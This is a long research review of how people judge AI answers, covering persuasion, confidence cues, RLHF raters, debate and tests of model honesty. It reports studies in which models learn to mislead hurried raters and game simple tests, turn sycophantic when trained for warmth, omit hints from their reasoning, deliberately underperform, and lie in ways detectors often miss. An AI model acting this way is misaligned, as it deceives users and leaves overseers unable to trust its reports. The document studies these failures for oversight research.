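The university credits the equal ratings to the fluent language, but the two chatbots would also have received equal ratings if people had noticed neither the style nor the errors. Measuring the effect of fluency requires comparing fluent and curt answers that are equally accurate. Readers' prior knowledge also matters. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can't spot mistakes and has little except style to judge by, and people have most reason to ask about subjects they don't know.

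A conversational style can raise trust even when the content is ridiculous. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, in either a highly conversational style or a flatter one. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who got the conversational version found the information more credible.

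Liao and Sundar think the conversational style made people less inclined to see the chatbot as a machine that lacks human intuition. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question. Both explanations concern conversational style rather than fluent, polished writing, since a flat, impersonal answer can also be well written. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style would have raised trust in correct answers as much.

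Friendliness can also change what a chatbot says. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five AI models to sound warmer. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that the warm versions were significantly more likely to make factual errors and to agree with users' false beliefs. Experiments that change a chatbot's manner but not its answers can't detect this, so they may understate the harm a warm chatbot does if users like it better and it is also wrong more often.

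In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and varied the chatbot's etiquette. People were less susceptible to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) when the chatbot was polite. Politeness and warmth may affect people differently, perhaps because a polite adviser leaves more room for disagreement.

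### Long explanations

People also seem to trust a chatbot more when it says more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and judge how likely the models' answers to multiple-choice or short-answer questions were to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments had 301 participants, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment.

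Steyvers and colleagues measured that second ability by how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored 75% to 78%.

This counts against Magnus's claim that signs of timidity or confidence in a chatbot's language are set independently of what it is claiming. That may be a fair description of the explanations, but the models did carry information about which answers were doubtful, although their wording conveyed little of it. A developer could in principle make the wording reflect that information, which would be impossible if a model had no more information than its users about when it was likely to be wrong.

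Koch thinks readers treat length as a sign of expertise. That might be reasonable with a human adviser, since someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, but a language model can write four paragraphs about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one. All three models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but people may not have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

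### Belief in the machine

Some of the confidence people see in AI comes from what they already think of it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) demonstrated this in seven experiments, each with 52 to 113 people. In the first, participants saw two patches of black-and-white noise, one containing a faint striped pattern, and watched another agent, supposedly a person or a robot, choose between them. After each choice, participants rated how confident the agent was, from 0 to 100.

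Participants thought the robot was more confident than the person, even though the same rules generated both agents' choices and response times. The same thing happened when the experimenters called the agent a "computer algorithm", and when it answered general-knowledge questions. The difference was smaller when the task was to recognize emotions, where people may expect less of a machine. In the last experiment, Colombatto and Fleming changed what participants believed about the agents' abilities, and this changed how confident the agents seemed.

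Participants in the striped-pattern experiments read no prose, so fluency can't explain the difference. But something like fluency did affect their ratings. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants thought agents were more confident when the agents answered quickly or seemed to find the choice easy. People tend to answer faster when they are sure, so speed is a reasonable clue to their confidence, but a chatbot's speed also depends on its hardware and how many people are using it.

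People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, so they may trust an AI system more because they assume it is sure of itself. Colombatto and Fleming conclude that even illusory confidence affects how trustworthy an agent seems and how willing people are to work with it. Koch cites an experiment by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to follow it too readily, even against their own interests.

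People can also trust AI too little. Koch describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. Loconte and colleagues' participants gave too little weight to an accurate AI lie detector. Whether people trust AI too much probably depends on whether they think machines are good at the task, and on how good they think they are at it themselves.

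### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Someone can rate an answer as credible and still not act on it. Capraro and colleagues (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, therefore looked at what people did when they could consult an AI model and were free not to answer.

The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked these questions because the model got them wrong almost every time. IBM Think reports that in the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time, and people with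 access to the model were right 9.2% of the time. Those with access were also about two and a half times as confident.

In three of the experiments, participants gained money for a correct answer, lost money for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These incentives made them more accurate and less likely to seek or follow the model's advice, but those with access to the model were still much less likely than the others to say they didn't know. The effect also occurred when the advice appeared unprompted, as AI answers now do in many search engines.

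Participants who followed the model may have been delegating sensibly, though Capraro and colleagues argue that they can't have been, because its advice was usually wrong. The participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. If chatbots had usually given them good answers to questions about films, they could reasonably expect another one. Saying "I don't know" less often isn't always worse, either. If a chatbot were right about nine such questions in ten, someone who always followed it would almost never decline to answer and would be right far more often than someone working alone. The experiments do show that people didn't notice, or didn't act on, whatever doubts they would have had without the model.

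Capraro told IBM Think that people usually respond differently to a human adviser, moving only part of the way towards the adviser's opinion. That contrast rests on earlier research with other tasks, so a person who claimed to remember the film might have been just as persuasive.

The experiments by Capraro and colleagues and by Liao and Sundar used answers that were always or nearly always wrong, so they can't show how often people misplace their trust in ordinary use. That depends on how often chatbots are wrong as well as how often people believe wrong answers. If people accepted 80% of wrong answers, for example, a chatbot that was wrong 2% of the time would mislead them 1.6% of the time, and one that was wrong 20% of the time would mislead them 16% of the time. The Radboud researchers compared a chatbot that was wrong with one that was right, which doesn't show how common wrong answers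 are either. Steyvers and colleagues used real answers from models, but to test questions rather than questions people had asked for their own purposes.

People can also overestimate themselves after using a chatbot. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 participants solved logic problems like those in law school entrance tests. In the first study, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgment rose and fell with the confidence an AI system expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was removed.

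### Telling users when to doubt

One possible remedy is for the chatbot to say how sure it is, but this only helps if it hedges more often when it is wrong and readers understand the hedge. Koch cites Steyvers and colleagues' work as evidence that stating a model's confidence in calibrated terms can partly reduce overreliance. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other attempts. In one, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed how much people trusted and relied on a model, although the effect depended heavily on the exact phrase. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept errors but more likely to reject correct answers.

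A general warning has done better in at least one experiment. *Fakes of Varying Shades (2024)* reports that, in a test with 419 people, a warning about hallucinations made false text seem less accurate without significantly affecting ratings of genuine text. The warning can't have identified which statements were false, so presumably it prompted people to use knowledge they already had. If so, it would help less with an unfamiliar subject.

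Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta at the time, ran a much larger experiment on the signs an app might display with an answer. Each of 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly looked at a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the plant was to water it every day and keep it in direct sunlight. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree".

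The researchers assigned confidence levels to answers without regard to whether the answers were right. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, correct answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.62. Answers marked as high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the uninformative label affected people's ratings about as much as correctness did. Both differences are small. If ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time.

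The experiment therefore shows that people respond weakly to such labels, but it does not show that the labels help them. A label that tracked accuracy should help a little, but probably not much when people respond this weakly, since they rated even answers marked as low confidence above the middle of the scale.

When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot's answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust in the chatbot. Trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. People evidently care a great deal about accuracy when they can see it, but outside an experiment they often never find out whether an answer was right.

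Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that confidence labels have so little effect partly because people interpret them differently. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to, even though the label was supposed to encourage checking.

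### Checking the answer

Many chatbots now link to their sources, so people can check answers for themselves. This partly answers Magnus's complaint that chatbots have no authority, since a reader can rely on the source instead. But Warren and colleagues note that chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent sources, and that people often don't follow the links. They cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which providing sources made people more confident in their answers. People who checked the sources got better at deciding when to rely on the AI, although they still sometimes relied on it too much. A link may therefore make an answer look well supported even to people who don't open it, as polished prose can.

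Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom 94.7% said they checked some answers but not all. Only 14 people said they checked every answer. The most common methods were searching online, looking at the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users had said. These results are self-reported, and people may have exaggerated how often they check.

Liao and Sundar's health experiment recorded whether people checked the chatbot's answer. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others could click a button to see whether evidence backed the answer, some had to click it before continuing, and the rest had neither icon nor button. Nearly half of those who had the option checked. Trust fell only among participants who clicked the button, so the icon alone did not lower it.

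Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may have been more skeptical to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. A fairer test would compare everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button, because people were randomly assigned to those groups. The button also led to a ready-made check of a claim that was certainly false. Checking a real medical claim takes longer, and the reader may not know which website to believe.

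Asking the chatbot more questions doesn't seem to be a good substitute. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to solve quizzes, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. People who caught more of the errors tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted. Those who caught fewer copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated over a false answer, asked a follow-up question, and then accepted the answer anyway. This resembles Levine's probing effect, in which hearing someone question a speaker makes listeners more trusting but no more accurate.

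These habits may be signs of carelessness rather than its cause, so making people edit what they paste might not help them notice more errors. Liu and colleagues also set time limits short enough that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish, whereas someone with an afternoon to plan a trip might check the train times.

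## Experiments on AI persuasion and on human ratings of AI answers

People who argue with a chatbot often change their minds. They could take this as a sign that the chatbot was right, because true claims should be easier to support with good arguments. Similarly, AI developers who train models on people's ratings rely on people to rate accurate answers higher. Experimenters can test the first assumption by having an AI argue for answers they know are right or wrong, and the second by checking whether the answers people rate highly are correct.

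### What a change of mind is worth

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, this partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

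| Partner | Correct when partner argued for the right answer | Correct when partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than people at persuading quiz takers of both right and wrong answers. People working alone were right 70.2% of the time, so the answer they rejected had about a 30% chance of being right. When Claude argued for that answer, it persuaded 41% of the people who would have been wrong (about 12 of every 30) and 22% of those who would have been right (about 15 of every 70). The fact that someone switched was therefore some evidence for Claude's answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. That would raise the chance that Claude's answer was right from 30% to 45%, so the quiz taker would still have done better to keep the original answer.

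This calculation treats the differences between groups as the number of people who changed their minds. It also applies only to an AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary chatbot is right much more than half the time, so a person it persuades is more likely to end up with the right answer. But most of that person's confidence should come from the chatbot's record of accuracy rather than from how convincing it was.

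Quiz takers became warier of Claude after it argued against a right answer and they stayed at least 80% sure of that answer. They then followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop with human partners. Testing a source on familiar matters thus gave people some protection, but only if they happened to know an answer that the AI disputed.

### What makes an AI persuasive

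Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments on political opinions. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had assigned. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

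The researchers then used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims the models had made. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
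| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (March 2025 version of GPT-4o) |
| Picking the reply that a second model expects to be most persuasive (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Using ten times as much computing power in pre-training would add about 1.6 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. Some strategies based on psychological theory, such as moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

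The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The conversations Hackenburg and colleagues tested had about six claims on average, of which 16% were inaccurate. When they combined everything that seemed to increase persuasion, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate.

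False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, a model told to make up information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. So inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making more claims, and listeners were about as willing to accept a false claim as a true one.

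### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders on ten British policy issues. Participants again rated their opinions before and after a written conversation, without knowing whether their partner was human. The table shows how much each human group shifted opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much more the AI shifted them.

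| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours studying what the AI would have said in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

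The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the coached debaters' message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the difference between their effects on opinion was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The number of factual claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

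This is good evidence that the AI won by supplying more information rather than by being more eloquent. The restricted AI still wrote fluently, though short messages may have left less room for style. Participants who talked to it gave lower ratings mainly for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, we can't tell from it which mattered most. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

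Confident wording is a possible alternative explanation. In the quiz experiment, Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than human partners, and Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that this might explain part of its advantage. In the later study, the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and still won, so confident wording is unlikely to be a general explanation, although the AI also hedged less than people did.

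Participants could barely tell when the AI or a human persuader was making false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up." Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Among participants the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study tested only text conversations between strangers, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared material. A canvasser at the door, or a friend, might do better against an AI.

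### Correcting false beliefs

An AI that supplies a lot of information can also correct mistakes. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The model answered the evidence each person found convincing, which few human debunkers have the knowledge or patience to do. This supports Mercier's view that people respond to good arguments, even on subjects where they are thought to ignore them.

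*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the same method could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for or against it. Fact-checking later rated 91% of these theories false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

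Participants thought the AI that promoted the theory had better arguments and gave them more new information. They may have liked hearing support for an idea they already found plausible. Their feeling of having learned something important was therefore no sign that the AI was right, and if anything was weak evidence that it was wrong.

Very large changes of mind were better evidence that the AI was right. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points in the direction it argued, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Since nearly all the theories were false, a change that large had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favor of the AI being right. False beliefs from these conversations were easy to correct. When the AI later told people that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims, their belief in the theory dropped below where it had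 started.

Truth gained a clear advantage when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The model still reduced belief in the theories by 11.0 points when arguing against them, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for them. Only about 6% of its claims in favor of the theories were clearly false, so it must have raised belief largely by selecting and arranging claims that weren't clearly false, much as a person does when paltering. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Whether an AI's persuasiveness is evidence of truth may therefore depend mostly on its instructions and training, which the listener usually can't see.

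### People as graders

Training with human ratings, as in RLHF, puts the rater in a similar position to someone an AI is trying to persuade. The model can earn rewards for wrong answers that look right, even if no one intends this.

In an early test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks: answering questions about a long passage and defending the answers, and writing computer programs. Human evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

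RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the reading task, depending on which ratings the researchers used for training, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. The share of correct answers barely changed. With the more general set of ratings, evaluators approved about 70% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 47%. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to use.

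The short time limits made these mistakes more likely, since few people can read a passage of several thousand words and check an argument about it in three minutes. In the programming task, the researchers also trained the model with an automatic reward for passing the two simplest tests. They had found that human evaluators relied on such tests, but a developer with better tests would not have to reward programs this way. The results show that RLHF can teach a model to look right when its raters are hurried or poorly equipped, but not how much today's training does this.

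Researchers have since seen the same pattern with other judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI model as the judge. As training went on, the judge approved more of the answers, but fewer of them were correct. Similarly, in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the open models became less accurate when their replies were chosen for their expected effect on people's opinions. Neither study repeats the original test with human raters, but both suggest that approval becomes a worse measure of accuracy when a model is optimized for it.

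### Long, assertive and friendly answers

In earlier studies cited by Wen and colleagues, people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. One of these studies, by Samia Kabir and her colleagues, compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers from human programmers. About half of ChatGPT's answers contained mistakes, which participants overlooked 39% of the time. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, often because they were thorough and well written.

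Such preferences can distort public rankings as well as training. On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site works out a strength score for each model from millions of votes. In August 2024 its operators introduced a correction for style, which adds an extra term to the usual formula:

log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (difference in style)

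Style here means the length of the answer and its formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The weight w and the strengths are estimated together from the votes. If users tend to choose longer answers whichever model wrote them, the formula attributes those wins to length and not to the model. Length mattered much more than formatting. After the correction, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

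The correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, though, so it may unfairly lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful detail. It also doesn't adjust for an assertive tone or flattery. Even corrected votes don't measure accuracy, because users often don't know the right answer.

Friendliness is a clearer case of a pleasant style that comes with worse answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports the Oxford experiments on warm chatbots in detail. The researchers trained the models on thousands of chatbot replies that they had rewritten to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. Across questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher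 on average. It was 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. The average effect on plain questions was smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

Training in general doesn't seem to be the cause, because models trained to sound cold did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models also did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Their answers were shorter than the originals', but this explained little of the difference. Longer answers were slightly more accurate, which is another reason not to treat length simply as a fault.

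The researchers think that models learn from human writing that people who sound warm also tend to avoid contradicting each other. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they also tried simply instructing two models to be warm. This caused smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy, so a developer may be able to add some warmth while losing less accuracy.

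### Two AIs before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which made the better case. The winner receives a reward in training, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge needs to recognize a good objection but doesn't need to know the answer. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Goldman warned that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. That is less of a problem here because both sides are equally skilled, but one answer may still be easier to argue for.

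Early debate experiments often used questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and his colleagues reported that human judges who couldn't read the story were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between AI models, compared with 60% without one. Carro, Mester and colleagues review less encouraging results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Debate helped less reliably when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and another study found that it helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

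Carro and colleagues' own experiments used unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong statement half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

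Debate's advantage is less certain than it looks from these figures. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, and the debate group happened to start ten points lower. The final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of that size. However, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

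Combining several people's judgments may help further. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges' answers and gave more weight to the more confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. AI judges gained less consistently than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

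Debate can also make training more reliable. In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues had the model solve each problem and then criticize its own solution, and the weaker AI judge read both before deciding whether the solution was right. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Rewarding answers that a program had checked gave 77.3%, so debate closed nearly half the gap.

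It worked only because the researchers limited the length of the criticism. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also have kept the critic from fully explaining some real errors.

Human judges are vulnerable to rhetoric too. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a persuasive trick, such as jargon, a logical fallacy, extra length or heavy emphasis on an early piece of information. Each of 369 participants read one debate, but not the original story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

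The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself, though all four estimated effects were in the same direction. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so jargon probably has a smaller effect on average. Only 30% of participants could identify the side that had used a trick, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side.

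The order of speaking mattered even more. Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Averaged over both orders, they did little better than guessing. The stories may have been unusually hard, because the researchers picked the innocent suspects whom earlier readers most often blamed. Participants who said they focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but the participants who focused on it may simply have been better at solving mysteries.

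## Tests of whether AI systems' accounts of themselves match what they do

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded from conversations with the company's language model LaMDA that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings of its own. Its replies had described loneliness and a fear of being switched off. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told the Washington Post. Google replied that the evidence didn't support his claim, and later dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

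Lemoine had asked LaMDA whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it answered yes. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear. That is plausible, but it would explain his own conversation equally well. A model trained on human dialogue can produce moving sentences about loneliness whether or not it feels anything, so they are very weak evidence either way. Researchers have since made more progress with narrower questions, where they can compare a model's account of itself with something else they know about it.

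### Whether a model means what it says

Testing a model's sincerity requires some way to find out what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the sentence, or have learned to say it as a reflex.

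Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to deceive. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding, so a detector that finds no lie in one of these models may be correct.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own and first checked that the models held the hidden beliefs. One type treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but says it has no information when asked whether the user is male or female. Another type deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's reasoning text clearly stated the hidden belief. They then tried new kinds of question where the belief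 would matter but was not mentioned. The better versions of the gender models acted on the belief in 78% of these tests, and the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming in 94%.

Three of the four detectors don't need the reasoning text. Two are probes, simple programs trained to recognize lying from a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The third checks the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions for a pattern that suggests lying. Each detector's score in the table is the average of the percentage of lies and the percentage of honest statements it classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%, and Bond and DePaulo's human judges scored 54%.

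| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe applied to the statement itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe applied to the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The fourth detector, another language model that read both the reasoning and the answer, scored 82% on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. Their selection was hard to avoid, because a test like this can include a lie only if somebody has shown that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection.

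Some of the drop in the table comes from the threshold for calling a reply a lie, which the researchers set so that a detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. At that threshold the first probe was almost useless on the trained models, yet it still scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time. A different threshold would have improved its results, but finding one would take known examples of that model's lies.

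Cooney and colleagues distinguish between a weak hope, that lie detectors can contribute to a wider investigation, and a strong hope, that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope well out of reach. Even the 82% figure supports this view. If a detector correctly classifies 82% of both lies and honest answers, and one answer in a hundred is a lie, only about 4% of the answers it flags will be lies. The detector would still help an investigator decide which answers to look at first.

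### Planting a hint

Whether a model's explanations are faithful is easier to test. The usual method is to plant a hint, in four steps.

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favors B.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer to B.
4. Count how many of these cases include an admission, in the reasoning text, that the hint played a part.

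faithfulness rate = cases that admit the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

Unlike the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, a model can be asked the same question twice with no memory of the first time, so the test can identify individual answers that the hint probably changed. Some of these answers might have changed anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

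In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more thorough explanation was not a more faithful one. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint. The models came to use the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

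Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The kind of hint also mattered. When the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, the model acknowledged its influence only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

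Most people who use a chatbot read its answer and skip the reasoning, if they can see it at all. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
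| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

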